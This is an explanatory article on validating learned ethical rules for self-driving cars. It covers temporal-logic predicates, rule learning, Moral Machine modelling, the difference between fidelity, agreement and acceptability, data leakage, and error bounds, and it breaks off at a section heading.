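# Validating learned ethical rules for self-driving cars with traffic data and simulated edge cases

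## What learned ethical rules are and how they are obtained

Some of the decisions a self-driving car's computer makes are ethical, meaning they settle whose safety, rights or convenience comes first when these conflict. Engineers can write rules for such decisions by hand. They can also have a program derive the rules from people's judgements about traffic situations, from recordings of driving, or from a neural network (a model with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers) trained to predict people's judgements. A rule derived by such a program is called a learned ethical rule. It is a readable statement of the form "if these conditions hold, the car should do this" that nobody wrote down beforehand.

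Most ethical conflicts in driving are small and arise in ordinary traffic. They are far more common than the unavoidable crashes that discussions of the subject often start from, in which every action open to the car harms somebody. A car stuck behind a parked van can cross the centre line or hold up everyone behind it. A car that leaves a cyclist plenty of room arrives later. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) considers a driver who speeds to get a passenger to hospital, and whether an automated system should take over the controls. Taking over would enforce the speed limit, but it would also override the driver and might harm the passenger. A rule for any of these situations ranks safety, legality, courtesy and progress against each other, even if nobody thinks of it as ethics.

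### The give-way rule in predicates

An invented rule, the give-way rule, serves as the example throughout. It requires the car to give way to a pedestrian who is waiting to cross if the car can stop comfortably. The pedestrian therefore takes priority over the passengers' progress unless stopping would require harsh braking.

Real traffic codes contain similar rules. Under the UK Highway Code, drivers turning at a junction should give way to people waiting to cross the road they are turning into. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) translated that rule by hand into a form a computer can check.

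For such a check the computer needs the rule's parts as predicates, which are yes-or-no or graded tests on the scene. The give-way rule needs three:

- *PedestrianWaiting*: is someone waiting to cross ahead?
- *CanStopComfortably*: can the car stop before the crossing without harsh braking?
- *GivesWay*: is the car braking enough to stop before the crossing?

*PedestrianWaiting* and *CanStopComfortably* are conditions that describe the situation, and *GivesWay* is an action predicate that describes what the car does in response. When both conditions hold, the rule fires, meaning that it requires the action. Logic programmers call a rule's conclusion its head and its conditions its body. Sharifi and Fallah (2023) obtained a short rule for motorway driving in *Symbolic Imitation Learning*. Its head is "changing to the right lane is unsafe", and its body is "the space on the right is occupied,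 or it is not a valid lane".

Braking takes time, so it would be unreasonable to demand that the car already be giving way at the instant the conditions become true. Temporal logic, a logic for statements about stretches of time, has two operators that help. "Always A" is true over a stretch if A holds at every moment in it, and "eventually A" is true if A holds at one moment at least. In this notation the give-way rule becomes:

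*PedestrianWaiting* and *CanStopComfortably* → eventually *GivesWay*

The rule needs a time limit, because otherwise a car could satisfy "eventually brake for a person" by braking far too late. *FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025), a system that learns temporal-logic rules for choosing among a car's candidate plans, uses a limit of four seconds. The same limit is enough here.

A yes-or-no answer hides how close a scene lies to the boundary. Narayanan (2019), in *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle to…*, objected to yes-or-no features in learned ethical rules because considerations such as respect for the driver's autonomy vary in weight with what the sensors report from moment to moment. Xiong and colleagues give each predicate a number between −1 and 1. A positive number means true, a negative one false, and the size expresses how clearly. The value of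 a whole rule then follows from its parts by taking minimums and maximums, where *a* and *b* are the values of A and B:

| Statement | Value |
|---|---|
| not A | −*a* |
| A and B | the smaller of *a* and *b* |
| A or B | the larger of *a* and *b* |
| if A then B (the same as "not A, or B") | the larger of −*a* and *b* |
| always A | the smallest value of A over the stretch |
| eventually A | the largest value of A over the stretch |

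"And" and "always" take the minimum because a single failure makes the statement false, while "or" and "eventually" take the maximum because a single success makes it true.

For example, a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) towards a woman who stands at the kerb 40 metres ahead. Stopping from speed *v* within distance *d* requires a steady deceleration of *v*²/2*d*, which here is 100/80 = 1.25 metres per second squared, ignoring the delay before the brakes take effect. If passengers find anything up to 2 metres per second squared comfortable, the margin is 0.75. The function tanh, which maps any number to the range from −1 to 1, turns this margin into a value of 0.64 for *CanStopComfortably*. If the car's perception software gives *PedestrianWaiting* a value of 0.8, the two conditions together take the smaller value, 0.64, and the rule applies. If the car then brakes for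 her and *GivesWay* reaches 0.7 within the four seconds, the rule as a whole scores 0.7. The car breaks the rule, with a score of −0.64, if it drives on and *GivesWay* never rises above −0.9.

If the woman is instead 15 metres ahead, stopping would require braking at 3.3 metres per second squared. *CanStopComfortably* falls to −0.87, so the rule does not apply. Its score is then at least 0.87 whatever the car does, because a rule counts as satisfied when its conditions fail. A car can therefore score very well on the give-way rule by rarely meeting a pedestrian. Dagda and colleagues avoid this problem in their compliance scores by marking a rule as inactive in scenes where its conditions fail and leaving those scenes out of the average.

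### Three routes to a rule set

Ethical rules can be learned from labelled cases using inductive logic programming, a family of methods that search for rules which cover every positive example and no negative one. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) recommend it for ethics in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* because it can work from few examples and because people can read and correct its output. To learn the give-way rule, such a program would need scenes that people had labelled "should give way" or "need not".

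GenEth applies this method to the question of when a car should take over from its driver. Each case compares two actions, and each action gets a whole number for how far it satisfies or violates each of five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm to people. An ethicist says which action is preferable, and the program subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's. In the hospital case, the better action is to leave the driver alone, and the differences are +2 for autonomy, −2 for the speed limit and +2 for harm. When a driver is far over the speed limit with no excuse, taking over is better, and the differences are −2 for autonomy, +4 for the speed limit and 0 for harm.

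The program begins with a principle so general that it ranks any action above any other. It then raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the principle no longer produces a wrong ranking. If this also excludes a correct ranking, the program adds an alternative clause. The program derived a five-clause principle from six cases. Under one clause, an action is preferable if it does better on the speed limit by at least 1 and worse on harm by no more than 1. Under this clause, taking over from the reckless driver is preferable, but taking over during the hospital run is not, because it does worse on harm by 2.

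The principle gives the right answer in all six cases, but it fails on a case that is easy to construct. Another of its clauses ranks an action above the alternative if it scores at least 1 higher on staying in lane, whatever the other differences between the actions. If a driver leaves the lane to avoid a child and an automated takeover would pull the car back, the lane clause ranks taking over above leaving the driver alone. The clause on preventing harm does the reverse, so the principle ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything an assisted-driving system would face, and they expect further cases to refine the principle.

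Rules can be learned from driving logs, which are plentiful but contain nearly all acceptable driving. A program that searches only for formulas the recordings satisfy can therefore return one that is always true, such as "the car is in its lane or it is not". *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) created bad examples by altering recordings so that the car sped, tailgated or ran a red light. A search program then proposed temporal-logic formulas, favouring short ones that accepted the original recordings and rejected the altered ones.

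The search used nuPlan, a large collection of driving logs, and recovered a rule to stop on red and speed caps that depend on the lane. It also found minimum values for the gap to other vehicles and for the time to collision, which is the number of seconds until impact if nobody changes speed or course. The thresholds came from the data, but the researchers had to specify part of the norm by hand beforehand, namely which direction is worse (for instance, that a smaller gap is worse than a larger one).

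Rules from this route can contain exceptions. One that FLoRA learned says that a plan which breaks the speed limit must eventually include overtaking.

A network may predict moral judgements well but still be unreadable. One way to extract readable rules from it is to train a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, to copy its answers. Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* that such a tree only approximates the network, so they trained readable trees to drive directly.

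Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used a neural network to help people improve a simple model. They fitted both to data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The simple model adds up a value for each person or animal at risk and subtracts penalties, such as one for swerving. Where the two models disagreed, the researchers looked for a principle that the simple one lacked. They compared it with the network rather than with the raw answers because the largest gaps between a model and raw answers are often noise. The researchers wrote the added principles themselves, and the result is a set of weights that someone would still have to turn into if-then rules.

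All of these are research systems. Anderson and Anderson checked their principles by giving ethicists a questionnaire. Xiong and colleagues and Nukapotula and colleagues tested their driving rules in simulation, and Paleja and colleagues went further, with a demonstration using fourteen small robot cars. None of these works reports a learned ethical rule being used in a car on public roads, and none describes what the developers of commercial self-driving cars have built into their software. This research therefore doesn't show whether today's robotaxis follow learned ethical rules.

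### Where an error can sit

If a car drives past someone who was waiting to cross, the fault may lie in the norm, in the rule's conditions, or in the perception system that detects whether those conditions hold.

The norm is at fault if the rule demands the wrong thing even when its conditions describe the scene correctly. Learning from people does not prevent this, because their judgements may depart from the standard the rule is supposed to meet. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, trained a network on two people's preferences about what a car should do in 200 unavoidable crashes. (The network produces choices, not readable rules.) The written standard was to minimise casualties, and the network's choices met it in only 42.5% of the test scenarios. Mbrice and colleagues attribute this to the raters, who favoured self-sacrifice. Two raters are too few to tell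 us much about people in general, and the low score could also have a simpler cause. Swerving left was the correct answer in half of all scenarios, so a network that never learned to swerve left would also have scored badly. If the raters were the cause, someone would have to decide whether they or the written standard was wrong, and more training data would not settle that.

A model can also learn a bad norm from driving data. Dagda and colleagues first trained a model to imitate an automated driver in a simulator. That driver reacted to red lights and to obstacles ahead. The model did not slow down in any test scene where the Highway Code's priority rule for pedestrians applied. They report that the demonstrations did not always comply with the traffic rules.

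A rule's conditions are wrong when they pick out the wrong scenes. With a comfort limit of 2 metres per second squared, the car in the example can stop for anyone at least 25 metres away. Xiong and colleagues cite a user study that puts the limit for braking at 1.13. At that limit the car needs 44 metres to stop, so the give-way rule no longer applies to the woman 40 metres away.

A missing predicate is harder to repair than a misplaced limit, because the learner can only combine the predicates it has. If its only predicate for people at the kerb is "someone is standing there", the give-way rule it learns will miss a person in a wheelchair, however many scenes it is trained on. Nukapotula and colleagues also learned rules from recordings of robots that people had steered along sidewalks. When they removed the signals about pedestrians, the rules caught 33% of socially wrong movements, down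 from 90%.

Perception can fail even if the rule is perfect. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a proposal for hand-written Highway Code rules that both people and cars could use, assumes the sensor readings are correct. Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*, distinguish perception, which detects what is on the road, from situation interpretation, which predicts what those objects may do next. The predicate *PedestrianWaiting* needs both, since the software may detect a woman at the kerb and still misjudge whether she wants to cross or is waiting for a bus.

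A test can also miss errors of this kind. Dagda and colleagues used a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, to read the predicates from camera pictures. After further training with the traffic rules as feedback, their best driving model showed no violations of the pedestrian-priority check on a test set of about 3,600 images. But the check relied on the vision-language model's reading of each scene. If that model had overlooked a pedestrian, the rule would not have triggered, and the check would have recorded no violation.

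## What it means for a learned rule to be valid

Researchers use three different standards to test a learned rule. Fidelity is how often a rule set gives the same verdict as the model it came from. Agreement is how often it gives the same verdict as the people whose judgements serve as the standard. Acceptability is whether what the rule demands is right or lawful, whatever people or models predict. Researchers can calculate fidelity and agreement as percentages of a set of cases, but they need a legal or ethical argument to establish acceptability.

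A rule can meet one of these standards and fail the others. Suppose a network learns from recordings made in a town where drivers never stop for people at the kerb, and a program extracts the rule "keep going unless someone steps into the road". The rule may match the network in every scene and so have perfect fidelity. Its agreement with the townspeople is low if they would like cars to stop, and high if they are used to the local habit and see nothing wrong with it. Even then, the rule goes against the Highway Code whenever someone is waiting to cross a road that the car is turning into. The give-way rule would be acceptable in that town, but it would often conflict with both the network's behaviour and the people's views.

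### Combining the percentages

A rule that closely matches an accurate network can be more or less accurate than the network. Suppose the give-way rule gives the same verdict as its network in 95 of 100 scenes, and the network's verdict matches people's in 95 of the same 100. The rule's verdict could then match people's in anywhere from 90 to 100 of those scenes.

With yes-or-no verdicts, wherever the rule and the network differ, one of them is right and the other wrong. If the five scenes in which they differ are the five that the network gets wrong, the rule corrects every error and scores 100%. If they are five other scenes, the rule keeps the network's five errors, adds five of its own and scores 90%. In general, if the rule differs from the network in a share *d* of cases, the network is wrong in a share *e*, and both happen together in a share *x*, the rule is wrong in

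*d* + *e* − 2*x*

of all cases. If the differences fall at random, *x* is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the rule scores 90.5%.

Disagreements between a short rule and the network it was derived from are unlikely to be random, and tend to occur in unusual scenes. The network may be unreliable in those scenes, in which case differing from it improves the rule, or it may have learned an exception that the rule omits. Only comparing the rule directly with people's judgements can show which is true.

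Even that comparison can mislead, because an average gives every scene equal weight. If 20 of 1,000 scenes show a wheelchair user waiting to cross, a rule that recognises only people who are standing can score 98% and fail all 20.

### A readable model of the Moral Machine data

The Moral Machine experiment collected about forty million decisions from people in more than 200 countries. Agrawal and colleagues used the 15.2 million in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The totals that their simple model reaches for the two groups, *v*_left and *v*_right, give the predicted share of people who would save the group on the left:

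P(save left) = e^(*v*_left) / (e^(*v*_left) + e^(*v*_right))

If the two values are equal, the prediction is 50%. If the left group's value is higher by 1, it is 73%.

The starting version of the model had twenty weights, one for each type of character (man, girl, dog and so on), and two penalties, one for a group that the car could save only by swerving and one for a group that was crossing illegally. Agrawal and colleagues fitted it to 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the other 20%, so no test dilemma had occurred in training. The model predicted 75.6% of the held-out decisions. A neural network with over three thousand adjustable numbers predicted 76.8%, so the simple model did not capture some pattern in the answers.

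The largest gap between the simple model and the raw answers shows why the researchers used the network to find this pattern. The gap occurred in a dilemma where 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill four people rather than a dog and three cats, compared with 11% to 26% in 44 similar dilemmas. The 99.4% figure was almost certainly a fault in the data, and both the model and the network had predicted a low figure.

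The researchers learned more from the dilemmas where the model and the network disagreed most. In one, a person was crossing illegally in front of the car, and an animal was crossing legally on the other side. The model added its penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing and predicted that 70% of respondents would let the person die. The network predicted 27%, and the true figure was 30%. People evidently put humans before animals whatever the signal showed, so the researchers added that as a principle. They went through this procedure four times.

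| Version | Accuracy on held-out dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.756 |
| Round 1: adds six contrasts, such as humans against animals and old against young | 0.760 |
| Round 2: adds finer contrasts, such as doctors against other people | 0.764 |
| Round 3: adds two-way combinations of the contrasts, the crossing signal and the need to swerve | 0.764 |
| Round 4: adds three-way combinations | 0.768 |
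| Neural network | 0.768 |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 0.804 |

The last row is a ceiling, because people disagree about these dilemmas and a model that gives one verdict per dilemma cannot match everybody. Even a table of the most common answers, which Agrawal and colleagues scored on the same data they used to build it, matches only 80.4% of decisions. An agreement of 76.8% is therefore much better than it looks. The four rounds added only 1.2 percentage points, or about 36,500 of roughly three million held-out decisions.

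Equal accuracy also does not guarantee fidelity. Two models that are each right 76.8% of the time could disagree in up to 46% of cases, if they were never wrong on the same case. Agrawal and colleagues do not report how often the final model and the network give the same verdict. The largest gap they list for the fourth round is in a dilemma where the model predicted that 56% of people would kill one of the groups and the network predicted 28%.

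The researchers had chosen the new principles after looking at the data, so some might have been flukes. They therefore ran three preregistered experiments with 2,086 paid online participants, putting their predictions on record beforehand.

One experiment concerned crossings without a signal, where nobody can tell whether a pedestrian is crossing legally. The model suggested that people give women and athletes in the car's path more benefit of the doubt than they give men and large people, and all eight predictions held.

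Another tested whether people excuse children who cross illegally, but excuse them less when an adult is with them. Ten of the twelve comparisons matched the predictions of whether they would be significant. The direction of the adult's effect is less certain. In the Moral Machine data, when the choice was between an old man and a boy crossing illegally in the car's path, 64% saved the boy, and 52% did so when each had an adult with him. The supplementary results for the new experiment, as printed, show 64% without an adult and 71% with one. Either the column headings are swapped or the effect reversed.

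The clearest result came from the remaining experiment, in which participants chose between saving a dog and saving a person, who was a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. Depending on the traffic situation, 63–78% saved the criminal, while 79–91% saved the other people. All eighteen comparisons were statistically significant. In the final model, a criminal has a weight of −0.093 and a dog has 0.333, and criminals do not get the bonus that other humans have over animals. Agrawal and colleagues call this dehumanisation.

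A rule that protects criminals less than other people would therefore predict judgements well, and the finding has been replicated with new participants. But a driver owes a pedestrian with a conviction the same care as anyone else, and it is hard to justify programming a car to take less.

A yes-or-no rule based on the majority would also depend on which group was asked. In the Moral Machine data, a majority saved the dog over the criminal in three of the six traffic situations. In the new experiment, a majority saved the criminal in all six. Both groups still gave criminals less protection.

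### Two raters and a codebook

Mbrice and colleagues trained a network, the Ethical Decision Head, on two people's preferences about unavoidable crashes. The written standard was a codebook that listed which action (staying on course, swerving left or swerving right) led to the fewest pedestrian casualties in each scenario. The two raters, who had no training in ethics, compared pairs of outcomes and picked the one they considered more ethical. The researchers fitted a scoring model to those choices, and its scores made up 70% of the reward used to train the network.

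The network made 17 correct choices out of 40 on the test, a score of 42.5%. When the researchers dropped the human feedback and used only a reward they had written themselves, accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

These figures are not directly comparable. The 90.3% cannot be a score on 40 cases, because 36 correct choices make 90% and 37 make 92.5%. It is the highest point on a training curve, and may be the share of correct choices in one batch of 2,048 practice decisions. It is fairer to compare the two training curves. The one with human feedback levelled off near 50%, so the gap is still large, but the peak is weak evidence of how the network would do on new scenarios.

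Both figures measure how often the network's choices match the codebook. Anyone who believes that a car should always minimise casualties can read them as measures of acceptability. Neither measures agreement with the raters, which Mbrice and colleagues do not report. Fidelity does not apply, because nobody extracted rules from the network.

The missing agreement figure matters because the paper's main conclusion is that the network faithfully learned the raters' preference for self-sacrifice. But Mbrice and colleagues also say that the scoring model overfitted to noise in the raters' answers, which would mean that it did not learn their preference faithfully. The network with human feedback also never swerved left in any of the 200 scenarios, and it's not obvious why a preference for self-sacrifice would rule out one direction. New answers from the same two raters could have shown whether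 the network had learned what they valued.

Mbrice and colleagues also trained a version of their network on a codebook they describe as Kantian, under which the correct action is always to stay on course. The network learned this rule reliably. As they point out, a program that ignored the scene would do just as well, so the result shows only that the training software worked.

### From predicting judgements to being right

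Some people have proposed the Moral Machine data as a check on whether an algorithm acts morally. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises that use and notes that, according to Edmond Awad, one of the experiment's designers, its original purpose was purely descriptive. The reasoning behind such a check has several steps:

1. The rule predicts people's judgements on new cases.
2. Those judgements express what the people surveyed think a car should do.
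3. The people surveyed can speak for everyone whom the rule affects.
4. If most people think that a car should do something, it should do it.
5. Therefore the car should do what the rule demands.

Testing can show that a rule predicts judgements on new cases, and Agrawal and colleagues have largely shown this for one kind of dilemma. The other premises are more open to dispute.

Survey answers may not express what people think a car should do. The Moral Machine made everyone choose between two outcomes. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) points out that many participants in similar studies took a neutral option when they had one, so forced choices may exaggerate preferences. The effect probably depends on the study's design. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025), 89 people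 in the Netherlands, most of them students, could reject both actions on offer but rarely did. People may also be inconsistent. Mbrice and colleagues cite earlier research in which people favoured casualty-minimising cars in the abstract but resisted them when they or their families would be at risk.

The validity of a learned rule also depends on who was asked. Gros and colleagues treat their participants as moral representatives of society. They fitted weights for six considerations, including physical harm, legality and the victim's responsibility, and the resulting model predicted 63.8% of choices in cross-validation (in which each part of the data serves in turn as the test set). They acknowledge that their sample of Dutch students limits how far the weights apply elsewhere.

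A larger sample does not remove the problem if groups want different things. Suppose 70 of 100 people think that a car need not stop for someone waiting at the kerb, and the 30 who disagree are the ones who walk most. A rule that follows the majority has 70% agreement, but it always overrides the walkers, who bear the risk. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) analyses the fairness of averaging preferences in this way. It assumes that the members of each group all think alike, but argues that the problems remain when opinions within a group vary.

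*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) takes the opposite position and proposes automating ethical decisions by combining people's preferences as if they were votes. Its Moral Machine data contain 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million people, or about 14 each. Nobody knows how all those people would have voted on the same dilemma, so the researchers could not check the system's decisions against a real vote.

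The most contested premise is that a car should do whatever most people think it should. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that preferences are facts about people, and that adding up facts cannot by itself show what is right. It considers the reply that following preferences is ethical because it maximises utility, the total benefit to everyone. But preferences may rest on prejudice or personal desire rather than on any estimate of utility, as the Moral Machine responses about criminals and dogs suggest.

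An objection from human rights goes further. The European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to protect everyone's right to life without discrimination. If a manufacturer programs a car always to hit the older of two people, the older person has no chance in a situation where either might otherwise have survived. Public approval would not justify such a rule, because rights are meant to protect people from majorities as well as from governments. Courts are also wary of using surveys to decide what counts as reasonable behaviour. In *Healthcare at Home v The Common Services Agency*, the UK Supreme Court said that the court has to apply a legal standard, and that witnesses cannot establish how a reasonable person would have acted by testifying to what they would have done themselves.

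Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) reached a similar conclusion. Its ninth rule forbids cars from distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, gender or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable accident. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

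This rule would exclude much of the Moral Machine model, because the model has separate terms for age, sex and fitness. The preference for saving more people might still be allowed. A criminal record is not among the rule's examples, but it is surely a personal feature too.

The ban's effect on agreement with people's choices can be estimated. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, an earlier version of their work, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) fitted several simple models to 12.5 million of the decisions. A model that gave all humans one value and all animals another predicted 63.0% of held-out choices, and a model with a separate value for each type of character predicted 73.2%. Treating all humans alike therefore lowers agreement by about ten percentage points, which on the commission's view come from distinctions that a car should not make.

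A more modest defense of surveys is that they inform public discussion without replacing it. *What should AI see?* (2022) accepts that merely introducing some of the Moral Machine's distinctions into a car's software might violate human rights. It still gives surveys an ethical role, because decisions about such software should involve the wider public, not just engineers and manufacturers.

The human-rights objection is also strongest against rules that rank people, and most traffic rules don't. The give-way rule, for example, applies to whoever is waiting. No human right determines whether its comfort limit should be 1.13 or 2 metres per second squared, so asking passengers and pedestrians seems a sensible way to choose. It is reasonable to let law and rights limit what a rule may demand, and to treat agreement as good evidence for choosing among the rules that remain. Even a rule that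 doesn't mention personal features needs checking against those limits, because it discriminates against wheelchair users if one of its predicates misses them.

### Asking ethicists instead

The public's judgements may rest on prejudice, so ethicists might provide a better standard. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. GenEth is supposed to capture what ethicists agree on.

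To check this, Anderson and Anderson devised an "ethical Turing test", named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by comparing its answers with a person's. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medication, responding to a patient who refuses treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched GenEth's. On every question, most of the ethicists agreed with the program.

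One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who matched the program on every question. Without that person, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85%. A larger problem is that about 60% of the questions were cases from which GenEth had learned its principles, so the program reproduces the verdicts on them by design. An outside ethicist's agreement with one of those verdicts shows that ethicists agree with each other, but it doesn't show that the learned principle works on new cases.

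Only two of the eight driving questions were new. One concerned a driver slightly over the speed limit, and the other a driver who starts to brake for a bale of hay. Neither involves a conflict between staying in lane and preventing harm, so the test could not have exposed the contradiction that arises when a driver leaves the lane to avoid a child. Anderson and Anderson expect that rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features more clearly could raise the score. But this would also make the test easier to pass without any change to the principles.

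In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) asked 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy to judge ordinary driving scenarios. In one, a parent who is late for the school run approaches a yellow light. The researchers varied whether the parent was caring or abusive, whether the parent stopped or sped up, and whether the child arrived on time or missed school after a minor accident. Another, with the same structure, involved driving a cat to an animal hospital. Participants rated the driver's conduct from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable).

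Obeying the traffic rules raised the average rating by 2.7 points, good character by about 2.1 and a good outcome by 1.1. A driver of good character who broke the rules scored 4.6, almost the same as a driver of bad character who obeyed them, at 4.7.

The researchers had expected philosophers of different schools to weigh these factors differently, with utilitarians, for example, caring most about outcomes. They found no significant difference. Co-author Veljko Dubljević says in a press release about the study, AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions*, that the schools "all reached the same conclusions". The data do not support so strong a claim, because only 37 participants fell into the group that puts duties and rules first. Each participant read one of the eight versions of each scenario, leaving an average of fewer than five people from that group per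 version. So small a sample could easily miss a real difference. The cat scenario also explained almost none of the variation in ratings, so the more reliable results come from the yellow light scenario alone.

It would be hard to turn these ratings into rules for a car. The drivers in the scenarios were human, and a car has no caring or abusive character to judge. Participants also knew how each journey ended, whereas a car has to act on the risk before the outcome is known. As Pflanzer and colleagues acknowledge, people may blame an unlucky driver more than a lucky one who took the same risk. A rule fitted to the written scenarios would therefore partly predict whom people blame after an accident, but a car needs a rule for deciding what to do beforehand, such as whether to brake for a yellow light. *Goodness behind a wheel* applies the same three-factor model to realistic traffic simulations,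 and ratings of realistic trajectories can come closer to what a car faces.

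## Testing a rule set on situations it was not learned from

About 60% of the questions in GenEth's test repeated cases from which the program had learned its principles, so the ethicists' agreement is weak evidence about new cases. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing on held-out data, which the learning program never uses. But a held-out case can be almost identical to one the program learned from, so how much a test shows depends on how its designers divide the data.

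### Degrees of unseen

| Held-out cases | What they still share with the training cases |
|---|---|
| New frames of a known drive | The same pedestrian, street, weather and driver |
| New drives | Often the same streets, and always the same local habits |
| A new city | Usually the same period, cars and sensors |
| A later period | Usually the same cities |
| A new combination of conditions | Each condition on its own |

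New frames are the weakest test because information about the test cases reaches the learner during training. The nuPlan driving logs, from which FLoRA learned its rules, contain 20 frames a second, so a woman who waits at the kerb for five seconds appears in 100 frames. If a program randomly assigns each frame to the training set (90%) or the test set (10%), there is a 99% chance that at least one of a test frame's two neighbours, a twentieth of a second away, is in the training set. A learner with many predicates can find a combination that fits this one encounter, such as a parked van on the left and a gap of 38 to 41 metres. A rule based on that combination will pass on the woman's test frames even if it is wrong about everybody else.

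*The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) measured the effect on a task outside driving, separating the colour of surfaces in an image from the light falling on them. The same type of network scored 17.65 decibels (higher is better) on random test frames, 17.28 on frames from a later part of the training scenes, and 16.16 on new scenes. So splitting each scene by time removed only about a quarter of the advantage that random frames had over new scenes. The effect can be much larger. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) cites medical research in which splitting MRI data slice by slice inflated test accuracy by 40–55% on small datasets.

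Engineers who know about leakage still run into it. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten engineers at a carmaker. All six who built or tested the learned models had encountered leakage at some point. One had pooled the images from several vehicles and split them at random. Another grew suspicious when a model did unexpectedly well in situations for which the team had little data. The engineers recommended splitting data by time and place, and keeping a fixed test set.

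A test on new drives can still revisit streets from the training data. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes a split of nuPlan in which data from the same city and day never appear in two parts, but the parts may cover the same region of a city. Such overlap matters a great deal for some tasks, as *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) showed for networks that draw a map of the road from sensor data. In nuScenes, a widely used dataset, over 80% of the validation and test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample. When the researchers separated the data geographically, some methods lost more than 45 points of average precision. A give-way rule should depend less on location than a map does, but it could still be fitted to how road users behave at particular crossings.

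A new city is a harder test. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained a network to imitate drivers in Las Vegas and tested it in simulations of four cities. With other road users replaying their recorded movements, it scored 0.57 out of 1 in Las Vegas, 0.49 in Boston, 0.39 in Pittsburgh and 0.23 in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. Readable rules can fail in the same way. Sharifi and Fallah's motorway rules give preference to overtaking on the left because the left lane is usually faster, and that preference would be backwards in Singapore.

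Some researchers therefore test on entire locations left out of training. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) trained its model on four recording sites from a German motorway dataset and tested it on two others. *Autonomous discovery of traffic laws with AI traffic scientists* (2026) checked whether a pattern in drivers' behaviour held in six cities from one dataset and two from another. Using two datasets also reduces the risk that a pattern comes from how one project collected its data.

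Testing on data from a later period shows whether a rule still works after changes in law, road layout and driving habits. nuPlan's split does not test this because it balances days across its parts. To test a rule on a new combination of conditions, such as a pedestrian waiting in heavy rain, designers keep each condition in the training data but hold out every scene that combines them. nuPlan can't be used for that example because Karnchanachari and colleagues excluded heavy rain and night driving.

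A test can also use people whose data was not used in training. *DriveDNA* (2026), a dataset for recognising driving styles, reserves 45 drivers for testing and uses none of their data in training. Similarly, a rule learned from people's judgements needs to be tested against the judgements of new raters. If the same raters judge the training and test scenes, high agreement may only show that the rule has learned those raters' preferences.

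### Counting each rule's errors

Testers need to count, for each rule separately, how often it fires, how often it fires wrongly and how often it fails to fire when it should. Suppose they collect 1,000 held-out encounters with people near the kerb, and a panel judges that the car should give way in 50 of them. The give-way rule fires in 40 of those 50 and never fires wrongly. It agrees with the panel in 99% of encounters, but it misses 10 of the 50 cases where the car should give way, or 20%. Agreement is high because the car doesn't need to give way in the other 950 encounters, so even a rule that never fired would reach 95%.

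Wrong firings should be measured as a share of all the times the rule fired, and missed firings as a share of all the times it should have fired. Dividing either count by all 1,000 encounters makes a rule that rarely applies look better than it is.

Forty firings without an error do not show that the rule never errs. If the true share of wrong firings is *p*, and the firings are independent, the chance that *n* firings are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A rule that is wrong 2% of the time would pass 40 firings with a probability of 45%. To find the highest error rate still compatible with a clean record, testers look for the *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

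(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, and therefore *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a rule fires 40 times without an error, its error rate is at most 7.2% with 95% confidence. With 300 error-free firings, the bound falls to 1.0%. The bound is roughly 3/*n* for *n* error-free firings, so showing that a rule is wrong at most once in a thousand firings takes about 3,000 of them. One wrong firing among the 40 would raise the bound from 7.2% to 11.3%.

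The formula assumes that firings are independent, but firings from the same drive are not. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which tests software that detects objects with laser sensors, sets *n* to the number of recorded sequences rather than frames, because frames from one sequence share objects, weather and road. If the give-way rule's 40 firings came from only eight drives, the cautious choice is *n* = 8. The bound then means that up to 31% of such drives could contain a wrong firing.

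The bound also applies only to the mix of situations in the test. If none of the 40 pedestrians used a wheelchair, the test gives no bound on the error rate for wheelchair users. Covering such rare cases requires separate methods.

### Perfect scores on familiar cases

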